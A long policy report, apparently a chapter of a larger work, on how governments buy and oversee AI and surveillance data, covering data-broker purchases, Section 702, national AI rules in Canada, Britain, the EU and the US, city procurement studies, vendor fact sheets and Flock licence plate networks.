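Labor costs used to limit surveillance. The Supreme Court relied on this in Carpenter v. United States (2018), reasoning that before the digital age police could rarely afford to follow anyone for long. Buying location data removed much of the cost of following people, but analysts still had to interpret the records. AI can now do a growing share of that work.

Suppose an agency buys a month of location records that contain no names. Software can find where each phone spends the night and match the address to property or voter records to identify the phone's likely owner. It can then list the clinics, churches and political meetings the owner visited, and find other phones that were often in the same places. An analyst could do this for one person, but software can do it for everyone in the dataset and rank them by whatever interests the agency. Language models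 can also draw on what people have written online, which older software handled badly.

The ODNI panel had warned that commercial data could identify everyone who attended a protest, and that combining data sets could expose people who appeared anonymous in each one. It also noted that agencies might use the data to train AI models. A model's inferences about a person can be wrong, because phones change hands, relatives share addresses, and someone who walks past a mosque every day may never go in. An officer who sees only a name and a score may not know which inferences the score depends on.

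A privacy review at the time of purchase can miss later uses of the data. An agency may buy a data set for one purpose and later run a more capable model on it without buying any new data. Safeguards would therefore need to cover new kinds of analysis as well as new contracts. The same problem arose in the Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic over AI analysis of bulk data about Americans.

### The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act

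Wyden and other members of Congress from both parties introduced the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act in 2021. It would have stopped police and intelligence agencies from buying many kinds of personal data that they would otherwise need a court order to get. It also covered data that a company had obtained by deception or by breaking a website's terms, and its sponsors named Clearview as a target. The House of Representatives passed the bill 219 to 199 in April 2024, but the Senate never voted on it.

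In 2026 supporters tied the proposal to the debate over renewing Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which was due to expire in April. Section 702 lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without individual warrants. This also captures Americans' messages to those foreigners, which the FBI can then search. Buying data from brokers is a separate practice, but reformers hoped that the government would accept a purchase ban in return for renewal. The Office of Sen. Wyden's *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* (2026) would renew Section 702 for four years and includes the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act as its second part. The heading of that part's main section mentions only purchases by federal law enforcement, although a summary from the Office of Rep. Lofgren describes a ban on purchases by the federal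 government. A rival bill, the SAFE Act, would require a warrant for purchases from data brokers, according to a Senate speech in the Congressional Record.

The House instead voted 235–191 for a three-year renewal without a warrant requirement for searches of Americans' communications, according to Nextgov's *House passes 3-year FISA 702 extension* (2026). After the Senate blocked it, Congress passed a 45-day extension. Another attempt failed in the Senate in early June, when seven Republicans and almost every Democrat opposed it, Common Dreams (2026) reported. The House also failed to advance an extension on 11 June, with 19 Republicans and 199 Democrats against, according to Free Press's *House Blocks Extension of Section 702 Spying Powers* (2026). Section 702 lapsed the next day.

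These votes are weak evidence of support for a purchase ban. Many opponents cared more about warrants for searching messages, and the House's three-year bill also contained an unrelated ban on a digital dollar. The lapse did not restrict data purchases. Collection under Section 702 also continued, because a court had approved a year of it in March. By one calculation, it can continue until 17 March 2027 (*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, 2026).

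In November the heads of the intelligence community, the Justice Department and the CIA asked Congress to restore Section 702, and some members wanted to add it to the annual defence bill. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and more than 25 other groups objected that adding it to the bill would avoid a proper debate, and again asked Congress to stop agencies buying data from brokers. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Security Without a Blank Check* (2026) had argued in August that the lapse gave Congress time for reform without the pressure of a deadline. The defence bill is a new deadline, and its supporters have a strong reason not to let a dispute over data brokers delay it. In mid-November negotiators had not settled whether the bill would include Section 702, and Congress had still not banned such purchases.

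## National rules for government use and purchase of AI, 2019 to 2026

A government can write rules for its own departments even where the legislature has set no limits on what agencies may buy. Canada did so in 2019 and Britain in 2021. The United States issued its main rules in 2024 and rewrote them a year later, while the European Union passed a law. Most of these rules require agencies to comply before they start using a system, but not before they sign the contract. An agency may therefore have paid for a system, and be keen to use it, before anyone has to assess it.

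### Canada's scored assessments

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers systems that make or support administrative decisions about the people and businesses a department deals with. Before a system goes live, the official in charge must complete and publish an impact assessment. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the questionnaire used for this, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation.

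The answers to the risk questions produce a percentage, and each quarter of the scale corresponds to one of four levels. If a project earns at least 80% of the points for mitigation, its risk score is reduced by 15%. A department that promises good safeguards can therefore move a system to a lower level, where the directive requires fewer of them.

A Level I system may make decisions alone, without any expert review. From Level II, the department must consult outside experts and publish their review or a summary of it. At Levels III and IV, a human must make the final decision. The department's most senior civil servant approves Level III systems. Only Level IV systems, which have the gravest effects, need approval from the elected politicians on the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers.

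The directive also has requirements that a department can realistically meet only through its contract with the supplier. The supplier must deliver every released version of proprietary software. The government must keep the right to test the software for an audit, investigation or court case, and to let outsiders examine it. Houston's school district had no such right when its teachers challenged their scores.

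Departments can still buy and try a product before assessing it, because the directive excludes test environments. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2021 text required departments to complete the assessment before launch but did not say when to publish it. The later text requires them to do both before launch.

It is unclear how many departments comply. Researchers at Western University in Ontario counted about 300 automated tools in the federal government in 2024, when departments had published only about twenty assessments. The government's own register, released in November 2025, lists more than 400 AI systems. Many of these tools don't need an assessment, because they make no decisions about people or are older than the directive. But the gap is large enough to warrant an explanation, and no outside regulator can demand one. The Treasury Board decides what happens to a department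 that breaks the rules.

### Britain's published records

Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template for describing how and why a public body uses an algorithmic tool. It covers tools that significantly influence decisions about the public or deal with the public directly. A department only has to publish a record of such a tool, and does not need permission to buy or use it.

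Hardly anyone used the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) when it was voluntary. The government made it mandatory for central departments in February 2024, but Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 published records by January 2025. Elena Hess-Rheingans, who led the rollout, told the Open Government Partnership that agreement "in a meeting doesn't mean teams will immediately submit" their records. Her team had to draw up a plan to get them. By May 2025 there were 59 records, 53 of them from the previous 12 months, according to Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025).

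The government then promised that by the end of 2025 it would publish records for every in-scope tool departments had identified by March of that year. It met the target, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site that counted 125 records in 2026. An unofficial collection, Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic transparency corpus*, has 136 records from 73 public bodies. The deadline helped, but the promise left out the public bodies attached to departments, and the departments themselves had drawn up the list of tools.

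When a member of Parliament asked in 2026 whether the government kept a register of its AI systems, the minister pointed to the transparency records, according to Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026). These records are the only public list, so nobody outside government can check them against a fuller one to find tools that departments have failed to report.

The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* also lets departments withhold information where publishing it might harm law enforcement or a company's commercial interests, or help people cheat the system. Outside central government, the guidance only encourages public bodies to publish, so police forces and local councils, which use some of the most intrusive tools, can choose not to.

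### The European Union's law and contract clauses

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places binding legal duties on both suppliers and the public bodies that use their products. Suppliers must test and document a "high-risk" system, such as one that helps decide who gets welfare benefits, before selling it. Public buyers should therefore receive evidence Houston and Wisconsin never had, although suppliers of most high-risk systems check their own compliance.

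Before first using most kinds of high-risk system, a public body must assess the effects on fundamental rights and send the results to a national regulator. It must also register its use in an EU database, and it may not use a system that the supplier has failed to register. Entries about policing, migration and border control go into a part of the database that the public can't see. Once the system is running, trained staff must oversee it and the body must keep its logs for at least six months. The Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

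Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned building face recognition databases by indiscriminately copying photographs from the internet, which is how Clearview built its product. It also bans police from using live face recognition in public places, except for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. Even then, a national law must allow it, and a judge or independent authority must normally approve each use beforehand.

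The EU AI Act's duties on high-risk systems have hardly been tested. They were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until as late as December 2027 for uses such as welfare and policing. Under the original date, they would have applied for only four months by December 2026. Public bodies were given until 2030 to make older high-risk systems comply. Many member states missed the August 2025 deadline for naming the regulators that will enforce the Act, and each country may decide whether those regulators can fine public bodies.

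A buyer who does not want to wait can use the EU's model contract clauses, which a Commission-backed group of procurement specialists updated in March 2025. There is a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. The full version commits the supplier to the AI Act's main requirements, such as those on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight, and lets the buyer audit compliance. Unlike most of the rules in this field, the clauses operate before the contract is signed, but they are voluntary. Nobody seems to publish a count of the contracts that include them.

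### The American memoranda before and after 2025

In the United States the main rules come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office. In 2024, under President Biden, it issued memorandum M-24-10 on using AI and M-24-18 on buying it. In April 2025, under President Trump, it replaced them with M-25-21 and M-25-22.

Much of the earlier policy survived. The first of the new memoranda, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), keeps the annual inventories of AI uses, the senior official responsible for AI in each agency, and extra safeguards for the riskiest uses, now called "high-impact". Agencies must test a high-impact system before deployment, write an impact assessment, monitor the results, train staff and offer people an appeal. If an agency can't reduce the risks properly, it must stop using the system.

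The new memorandum no longer includes three protections for individuals as separate duties. M-24-10 had required agencies to look for and reduce discrimination between groups, to notify people when AI contributed to a decision against them, and to let people opt out in favour of a human where practicable. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* found that the new memorandum also removed some uses from the list of those presumed to be risky. However, the memorandum requires agencies to disclose publicly any waiver that exempts a system from a safeguard.

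M-25-21 also gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to meet the safeguards. M-24-10 had required them to do so by December 2024 or stop using any system that did not comply.

A change in the definition of high-impact AI may matter more than any of this. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a "principal basis" for a decision with serious effects. M-24-10 contained that phrase too, but it also presumed that a listed use was covered if the AI "significantly influenced" the outcome. Without that presumption, an agency can argue that its software's output is only advisory. It is much easier to tell whether AI was part of the process at all than whether it was a principal basis. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* quotes Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden rules, as saying that the latter "can be really hard to tell."

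The Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal hiring policy, has already used this room for interpretation. In August 2026 it advised agencies that AI used to help evaluate job applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). But if software ranks a thousand applicants and a manager reads only the top twenty, the other 980 have in effect been rejected by the ranking.

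M-25-22 covers purchases and, unlike most national rules, applies before an agency signs a contract. The agency must bring together staff from different specialities and determine whether the planned use is high-impact. According to Federal Budget IQ's *White House Shifts AI Policy Direction*, contracts should give the agency enough access and time to evaluate the product independently, and vendors should disclose how they tested it. The memorandum keeps M-24-18's focus on vendor lock-in and government data, and adds a preference for American products. A later OMB memorandum required purchased AI to follow "unbiased AI" principles.

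There is little evidence of how well agencies follow the purchasing rules, because no public record shows how many contracts contain the recommended terms. GAO examined AI purchases at the Pentagon, DHS, the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) and the General Services Administration, and found that none was systematically collecting lessons from them, according to Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes*.

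### What the federal inventories leave out

The US government's inventories of its AI uses began with an executive order in 2020, and Congress later required them by law. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found more than 3,600 uses at 41 agencies in the 2025 inventory, 69% more than the year before. Some of the growth reflects better reporting. NASA's count, for example, rose from 18 to 425, mostly because it began to include research.

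The inventories leave out AI use by the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, as well as national security uses at other agencies, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). They also omit AI used by the Department of Government Efficiency, according to Brookings. Some widely used commercial products go into a separate, consolidated report under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026).

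Most of the entries give no information about who developed the system. Among those that do, contractors helped develop 72% of the systems in full use. The entries also often give too little detail to show what a system does. For example, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found an FBI tool whose output the Justice Department described only as "text".

An agency can go years without publishing the required inventory of its AI uses and face no obvious penalty. The Small Business Administration published no inventory from 2021 to 2024 and released its first in March 2026, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*. In 2023, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found deficient inventories at 15 agencies, according to Biometric Update's *US agencies not complying with AI laws and rules*. GAO can recommend changes but cannot order an agency to publish an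 inventory or switch off an AI system.

Agencies classified 445 of the 2025 uses as high-impact, up from 351 in the equivalent categories in 2024, but the share of all uses fell from 16.5% to 12.3%. The Brookings researchers could match just over 1,000 uses between the two years. Among these, 175 kept their risky label and 32 lost it, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. For more than half of the downgrades, agencies said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Across the whole inventory, agencies decided that 110 uses the rules presumed to be high-impact were not high-impact.

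More than 85% of the high-impact systems already in use lacked some of the required information about safeguards. Agencies may have carried out safeguards without reporting them, and some added the missing information around the April deadline. But where information is missing, the public and Congress can't tell whether an agency carried out the safeguards.

### The April 2026 deadline

FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to meet the AI risk management deadline. Its report, *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, is the best available evidence on whether the American rules stop any government use of AI.

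| Agency | What it did |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the safeguards for 90 systems; retired four others or moved them back to development |
| State | Retired one system; listed no appeal process for two others |
| Labor | Said it had paused or ended any use that fell short, without giving a number |
| Energy | Relabelled two Microsoft Copilot products as not high-impact |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Relabelled a records system; its one remaining system did not yet meet every requirement |
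| NASA | Said its one system had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed an unfinished independent review |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health, Commerce, Transportation | Published no update |

The rule had some effect, since the VA and the State Department withdrew five systems between them, though some might have been withdrawn without it. The Energy Department's relabelling may also have been correct, because an AI office assistant that drafts emails does not usually make decisions about the public.

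The missing updates are harder to excuse. The Department of Homeland Security had been partly shut down for more than 50 days when FedScoop published its report, but it had known about the deadline for a year. One of the department's systems is Mobile Fortify, an app that lets officers photograph people and check their faces against government databases. M-25-21 requires agencies to stop using high-impact systems that don't comply, but no outside body seems to have made any department do so.

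Agencies have barely used waivers from the safeguards for high-impact AI. FedScoop found one, for a document search tool at the Los Alamos laboratory that the Energy Department did not consider high-impact. A waiver requires a written justification and public disclosure. An agency that wants to avoid the safeguards has little reason to request one, because it can remove them altogether by deciding that the system isn't high-impact.

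### National security systems

Neither pair of memoranda covers AI in national security systems, which are mainly the computer systems used for intelligence, military command and weapons. The same commercial model can therefore fall under M-25-21 in a civilian office and under different rules on a classified network.

The Biden administration's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*, issued in October 2024, prohibited nine kinds of AI use. Some prohibitions mostly repeated existing law, such as the ban on using AI to unlawfully suppress free speech. Others added new policy limits. Agencies could not use AI to make the final decision on someone's immigration status, to infer a person's religion or politics from biometric data alone, or to replace humans in critical steps of a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

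For high-impact uses, the framework required a risk assessment, realistic testing and human oversight. An agency's chief AI officer could waive a safeguard for up to a year at a time, and the public would learn only the number of waivers. The inventory of high-impact uses went to the president's national security adviser. Just Security criticised the memorandum behind the framework, known as NSM-25, for not requiring agencies to report anything to Congress. The framework did, however, add waivers to the reports that agencies' civil liberties officers already send to Congress.

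On 5 June 2026, President Trump rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which appears to include the framework. Its replacement, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), ordered a new governance policy within 90 days, consistent with M-25-21 to the extent appropriate. That deadline passed on 3 September, and the government does not seem to have published the policy. It may have issued the policy privately, since the memorandum also called for a classified annex.

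NSPM-11 forbids using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". It makes commanders and agency heads responsible for respecting civil liberties. But it does not repeat the framework's list of forbidden uses, so some practices that the framework banned are now prohibited only if other laws or policies forbid them. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) says the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights.

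Two former officials are less dismissive in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Michael Horowitz, formerly of the Pentagon, sees more continuity than change, but doubts that people will trust this White House to carry out the memorandum's accountability provisions. Vinh Nguyen, formerly of the National Security Agency, notes that the memorandum draws a line against unlawful domestic surveillance but doesn't settle whether companies, the executive, courts or Congress should decide where that line lies. He thinks Congress should decide.

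The framework lasted 19 months, and a later president could replace its successor with a signature.

### Police face recognition in Britain

South Wales Police began using live face recognition in 2017, with a grant from the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. Cameras scanned everyone who passed, and software made by the Japanese company NEC compared their faces with a watchlist. Over about two years, the force used it roughly 50 times and may have scanned half a million faces. Parliament had passed no law about the technology. The police relied on their general common-law powers, data protection law and their own policies.

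Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, believed South Wales Police's facial recognition cameras had scanned him twice, once while he was shopping and once at a protest. He lost in the High Court but won in the Court of Appeal in August 2020, in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*. The judges found that the rules left individual officers too much freedom to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to deploy the cameras. The interference with privacy was therefore not "in accordance with the law", as the European Convention on Human Rights requires. The force's data protection assessment was deficient for related reasons.

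The third finding was that the force had breached the legal duty of British public bodies to consider how their actions affect different groups. It had never properly checked whether the software was less accurate for women or ethnic minorities. NEC kept its training data confidential, which the judges thought was commercially understandable, but they held that this did not excuse the police, who could not delegate their duty to a supplier. A public body that buys software it isn't allowed to examine may therefore be unable to use it lawfully.

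The ruling did not ban face recognition, and clearer policies could fix the main defect without a new statute. The force suspended its deployments, rewrote its policies and later started again. Guidance for all forces in England and Wales followed in 2022. South Wales and London's Metropolitan Police also commissioned accuracy tests from the National Physical Laboratory. The results, published in 2023, showed no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups at the setting the forces used, but more false matches for black people at lower settings. The case delayed and narrowed the use of the technology, and led to evidence that the police should have sought before buying it.

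The judgment did not slow the spread of face recognition for long. In December 2025, more than five years later, the Home Office opened a consultation on a dedicated legal framework. In January 2026, before the consultation closed, the government announced that it would increase the number of face recognition vans from ten to fifty. Parliament may still write strict rules, but police forces will already rely on the vans when it does.

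### Which duties bind an agency

A duty binds an agency when its officials can't drop it at will. A legal bar on use, an outside enforcer and publication make this more likely.

| Rules | Bar on use | Outside enforcer | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive | No launch before assessment | None; ministers oversee departments | Assessments and expert reviews |
| Britain's transparency standard | None | None | Records, with exemptions |
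| EU AI Act | Outright bans; no use of unregistered high-risk systems | National regulators and courts | Database, partly closed to the public |
| US memoranda | Must stop high-impact uses that fall short | None; GAO can only report | Inventories and waivers |

The American rule looks about as strict on paper as the European one. It is weakened by letting each agency decide whether its own systems are high-impact, and agencies have used that freedom far more often than they have asked for waivers. Canada's questionnaire gives departments less discretion because it calculates the impact level from fixed questions, though departments still supply the answers. The EU's bans should be the hardest to avoid because they don't depend on a score or on the user's assessment of its own software.

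Publication requirements work better when they set a deadline and list what is due, as Britain's experience in 2025 showed. They constrain agencies only weakly, because embarrassment is the only penalty for a bad record, and a missing record may embarrass nobody. They are still useful, because without the American inventories no outsider would know that agencies had downgraded 32 systems.

Outside enforcement has so far mattered most, and the British case did not need a rule specific to AI. Bridges won under general privacy, data protection and equality laws that already bound the police and that a judge could apply. No national AI rule then in force would have helped him as much. But unlike most people whose data an agency buys, he knew about the surveillance, because the police had announced it.

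## Studies of how officials buy AI, 2024 to 2026

In American cities, the people who would review an AI system often don't know that it exists, yet most national rules on government AI assume that somebody reviews a system before staff start to use it. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024), Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed 19 employees of seven cities between December 2023 and June 2024. Most of the employees worked in IT or innovation departments, and a few worked in purchasing. All seven cities already used AI from outside suppliers, and five had no capacity to build their own.

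### AI that arrives without a tender

These cities acquired much of their AI without inviting bids. Employees bought cheap subscriptions with a city purchasing card, used free services such as ChatGPT, accepted donations, or "piggybacked" on cooperative contracts. One city's generative AI pilot cost $5. When staff acquire AI this way, the city usually accepts the terms on offer without negotiating.

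Cities deliberately exempt small purchases. One procurement director said the cost limits were there to "triage risk", on the theory that the most expensive projects are the riskiest. That theory works for school buses, but even a free tool can do harm. An IT director recalled an employee who used a free transcription service that could have passed residents' information to its vendor. The same director's department often learned of purchases below the limit only after colleagues had made them. Another employee told the researchers that their city had never bought anything related to AI, but colleagues said it had.

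Some cities had closed these gaps. One city put even donations through a central review, and another built its AI review into the purchasing system that every department used. Cities with surveillance ordinances already had a process for some of the tools.

Johnson and colleagues conclude from 19 interviews that most AI reaches cities without formal competition. The interviews can't establish this, because the researchers began with contacts in four cities, large cities dominate the sample, and nobody counted the tools. Interviews can show how a tool gets past a review and how officials explain it. Measuring how often this happens would require complete purchasing records, which may not exist for free tools.

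Kim and Kesari (2026), in *How State Governments Should Purchase AI*, found that more than four in five state AI contracts in a dataset collected by EPIC came through a purchasing cooperative run by state procurement officials. Vendors competed for these contracts only once, usually in another state.

Kim and Kesari also classified 3,771 provisions in 215 AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah. They found that 77% were standard boilerplate, 5.3% dealt with transparency and 2.4% with fairness or accountability. The average contract had only about 18 provisions, so even these small shares amount to roughly one transparency clause per contract and fewer than one fairness or accountability clause for every two contracts. These averages don't show how many contracts had no such clauses.

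### From a free pilot to a council vote

Suppose the building department in Menlo Park, a small city in Silicon Valley, tries out software that sorts residents' complaints about unsafe buildings. The tool and its prices are invented, but the rules come from the July 2026 proposed version of the City of Menlo Park's *Award Authority and Bid Requirements*. The city manager can approve purchases of up to $100,000. Larger ones go to the city council, with some exceptions.

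| Step | Cost to the city | Who reviews it | Who votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month pilot | Nothing | IT department | Nobody |
| Renewal as a three-year contract | $80,000 a year | IT department and city manager | Nobody, except on the annual budget |
| Software update that ranks complaints by danger | Nothing extra | IT department, if somebody notices | Nobody |
| Larger version through a cooperative contract | $150,000 a year | IT department and city manager | City council |

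Menlo Park is stricter than some of the cities in the interviews, because its departments need the IT department's approval to introduce software, which should include even a free pilot. But the rule's stated purpose is to keep the city's systems standardised, so IT staff might not ask how the software determines which complaints are urgent.

The three-year contract is worth $240,000, more than twice the city manager's limit. The manager can still sign it, because an exception covers agreements of up to three years that cost no more than $100,000 in any year. The first paid contract should normally follow the city's competition rules, but the department can ask the manager to waive them for the sake of continuity, and it would have a plausible case after six months of use. Later renewals of required licences need no competition.

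The update then changes what the tool does. Inspectors start with the buildings at the top of its list, so the vendor's idea of danger affects which buildings the city inspects. Mulligan and Bamberger described this kind of hidden policy choice. Menlo Park's policy treats a material change in what the city is buying as a new purchase, but somebody has to notice the update and decide that it is material, and there is no change on the invoice to alert them because the price is the same.

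If the vendor charged $25,000 for the ranking feature, the city would have to amend the contract, and the policy is inconsistent about who approves that. One passage requires council approval if an amendment takes the contract's total value above $100,000, while another lets the manager approve increases as long as the amendments alone total no more than $100,000.

The council votes only in the fourth year, when the department wants the larger version. Members could still refuse, though by then inspectors may have relied on the rankings for years. Using a cooperative contract doesn't raise the manager's spending limit. In Chula Vista, near San Diego, the same purchase would probably never reach a vote, because the city's *Cooperative purchasing agreements* requires council approval only above $2 million.

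Spending limits save councils a lot of time by letting officials sign smaller contracts without a council vote. In the City of Santa Ana's *Amend City Manager Contracting Authority* (2022), staff calculated that a $250,000 limit would have let the city manager sign 102 contracts in a single year. Together they were worth $11.8 million, about 4% of the roughly $300 million the city spends through contracts annually. Skipping those votes is sensible if price is a good guide to a contract's importance, but it is a poor guide for software that influences decisions about residents.

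### AI added to software a city already has

Unrequested software updates are a problem for cities. Six of the employees whom Johnson and colleagues interviewed had struggled to switch off AI features in software that their cities depended on. Two described vendors that refused to let the city opt out of new features, and three had been unable to keep city data out of AI training. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker. Dropping a video service is feasible because it has many competitors, but replacing the software that runs a city's email and documents is much harder.

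Johnson, Silva and Heidari (2025) report in *Want Accountable AI in Government?* that vendors increasingly add such features to existing contracts without telling the public or city staff. Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements*, suggest that contracts should require notice when a system's behaviour changes, buyer approval of model updates, and guarantees that critical functions stay stable. Such terms would have alerted Menlo Park to the ranking feature. But the proposal comes from a review of other research, not from negotiations with vendors, and a city that piggybacks on another government's contract often can't add its own terms.

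### What vendors disclose in fact sheets

San José launched the GovAI Coalition in 2023 so that state and local governments could share contract terms and other tools for buying AI. By 2026 it had more than 3,000 members from 900 agencies, and that April San José's council approved turning it into an independent non-profit. Its best-known product is the AI FactSheet, a form that asks vendors 23 open questions on topics including training data, testing and known limits. San José's privacy office approves low-risk purchases quickly, but for high-risk ones it carries out an impact assessment and requires a completed fact sheet.

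Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, examined the 39 fact sheets that vendors had submitted to the coalition by October 2025 and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. Two researchers scored each sheet from 1 to 3 on several subjects, using a published rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group.

Vendors were best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 fact sheets got the top score on that subject. Twenty-two got the lowest score on training data. One vendor disclosed only that it had used "tens of thousands of images", and another said only that its methods were proprietary. Twenty-one fact sheets gave no performance results, although 18 of these mentioned some way of measuring performance. Vendors that did give results had tested on private data, so a buyer couldn't check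 a claim such as 90% accuracy or compare two products.

Officials therefore couldn't use most of these documents to judge whether a system was accurate or fair. The coalition's reviews didn't solve this problem, because they mainly checked that the forms were complete.

Vendors gave some understandable reasons for holding back information. The coalition publishes many of the fact sheets in a searchable register, and vendors expect anything they tell a government to reach competitors through public records requests. Several also build their products on models from larger companies and don't know what data those companies used. But potential buyers can also see the register, which encourages vendors to advertise. One vendor promised in its fact sheet to "revolutionize government operations".

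Kuehnert and colleagues think fact sheets are still useful for starting a conversation. An official who reads that a vendor controls bias through "human review" can ask who does the reviewing and what they look for. Some interviewees said this had worked for them, but the study did not measure whether such conversations led to better information or different purchases. The researchers also volunteered in the coalition, which gave them unusual access but may have made them more sympathetic to it.

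Kim and Kesari want states to make fact sheets a condition of winning or renewing a contract. This would give vendors a stronger reason to fill them in, but not necessarily to give useful answers. A form that required specific test results on a named dataset would leave less room for advertising than one with open questions. Buyers could also test the product themselves before signing.

### What a buyer can change afterwards

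A public body that finds a problem after signing a contract may have few ways to fix it. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) examines this at a public college in Ontario, Canada, that uses bought software to predict which new students won't finish their courses. Advisers contact the students whom the software flags. The college can choose what data to supply and can adjust the resulting scores, but its staff can't change how the software calculates them.

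The researchers could not experiment on the vendor's model, so they trained a similar one on the college's records of 168,550 students. They then tried six published methods for making its results fairer, treating the model as one they could not inspect or change. Before any correction, the model predicted success for 92% of international students and 76% of domestic ones.

None of the methods worked well. Two of them, as the researchers had set them up, assumed that the smaller group was the disadvantaged one. They therefore favoured international students, who already had the better predictions, and widened the gap. Another made the rates nearly equal by flagging about half of all students. At a college with 15 advisers and 3,000 new students, each adviser would then have about 100 people to contact in the first weeks of term.

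A fourth method nearly removed the gap between men and women in how often the model correctly identified students who would succeed, but it did this by predicting success for almost everybody. The share of struggling women wrongly predicted to succeed rose from 56% to 84%, and the share of struggling men rose from 41% to 73%. Advisers would never have heard about these students. McConvey and colleagues call this "fairness theatre", because the figures on the college's dashboard improve while students are no better off.

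The experiment shows that adjusting scores is a weak substitute for control over the model. It does not show that buying the software caused the unfairness, because the researchers did not test what the college could have achieved with full access. Some of the difficulty is mathematical and would also affect software built in-house, because no method can satisfy every common definition of fairness at once when groups actually succeed at different rates. The college also supplied the definition of failure, which included students who transferred elsewhere.

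Knowledge of the students helped in one case. When the researchers set one of the misdirected methods to favour the group with the lower predicted success rate, the gap between domestic and international students fell from 16 percentage points to 9. The college could have identified that group from the scores alone. But the model also missed more struggling domestic students after the change.

### Why officials say reviews fall short

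The city employees whom Johnson and colleagues interviewed mostly blamed a lack of expertise, staff and bargaining power. A purchasing specialist said, "I don't really know what the risks are to working with AI." A privacy specialist's department asked vendors for performance figures but had nobody who could tell whether they were good. One team bought a chatbot without discussing the risk that it would give residents wrong answers. People with government experience told Cohen and colleagues that federal chief information officers also often come from sales or business and lack technical expertise.

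Even well-informed officials could not always get answers, because vendors refused to share accuracy figures for different demographic groups or to confirm whether they would train their models on city data. In some cities, the reviewers had no power to stop a purchase, so it went ahead. In another city, an IT director rejected a product because the vendor called basic performance information proprietary. The director had the authority to do this because the city council had adopted a policy that made AI reviews mandatory.

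Few of the explanations interviewees gave involved avoiding scrutiny, although many employees found formal competitions slow and cumbersome. The interviews are good evidence about the people who run the reviews, but weaker evidence about colleagues who bypass them. Many of the cities had to approve their staff's participation, and an official who had hidden a purchase from the council would be unlikely to volunteer for an interview.

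Denver kept using licence plate cameras without the council's approval, and a shortage of staff doesn't explain why. The city installed 111 of Flock's cameras in 2024 for an eight-month pilot, according to Government Technology. The mayor's office proposed an extension but, after a public backlash, asked the council to reject it, which it did unanimously in May 2025. That summer the mayor's office approved a new contract for just under $500,000, the amount above which the council must vote. A further extension cost the city nothing, so it needed no vote either, Denver7 reported. The city's auditor refused to countersign a Flock contract, but the mayor's office replied that it had taken effect when the mayor signed it, according to CBS Colorado's *Denver auditor refuses to sign city's current contract with Flock Group*. The mayor dropped Flock in February 2026, and his office indicated that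 the contract with its replacement, Axon, would go to the council (Colorado Politics, 2026).

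## Licence plate reader networks and cancelled contracts, 2024 to 2026

Denver's licence plate cameras came from Flock Safety, an Atlanta company that investors valued at $8.4 billion in April 2026 (Primack, 2026, *Flock is laying off 28% of its staff*). Since the start of 2025, hundreds of local governments have ended or decided not to renew their contracts with Flock. Lock-in usually makes a working system hard to give up, so these cases help show what lets a public body change its mind.

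### How the search network works

A Flock camera photographs the back of each passing vehicle. According to Michigan Public (2026), software reads the number plate and records details that police can search by, such as make, model and colour. It also compares each plate with a "hot list" of vehicles that may be linked to a crime, and alerts officers when one passes.

Police can also search cameras in other cities and states, so a detective can trace a car far beyond the city limits without asking anyone there. Every new customer makes the network more useful to the others, which gives Flock a commercial reason to encourage sharing. The Berkeley Police Accountability Board thinks this explains why the company's widest sharing settings have repeatedly been on without local police knowing.

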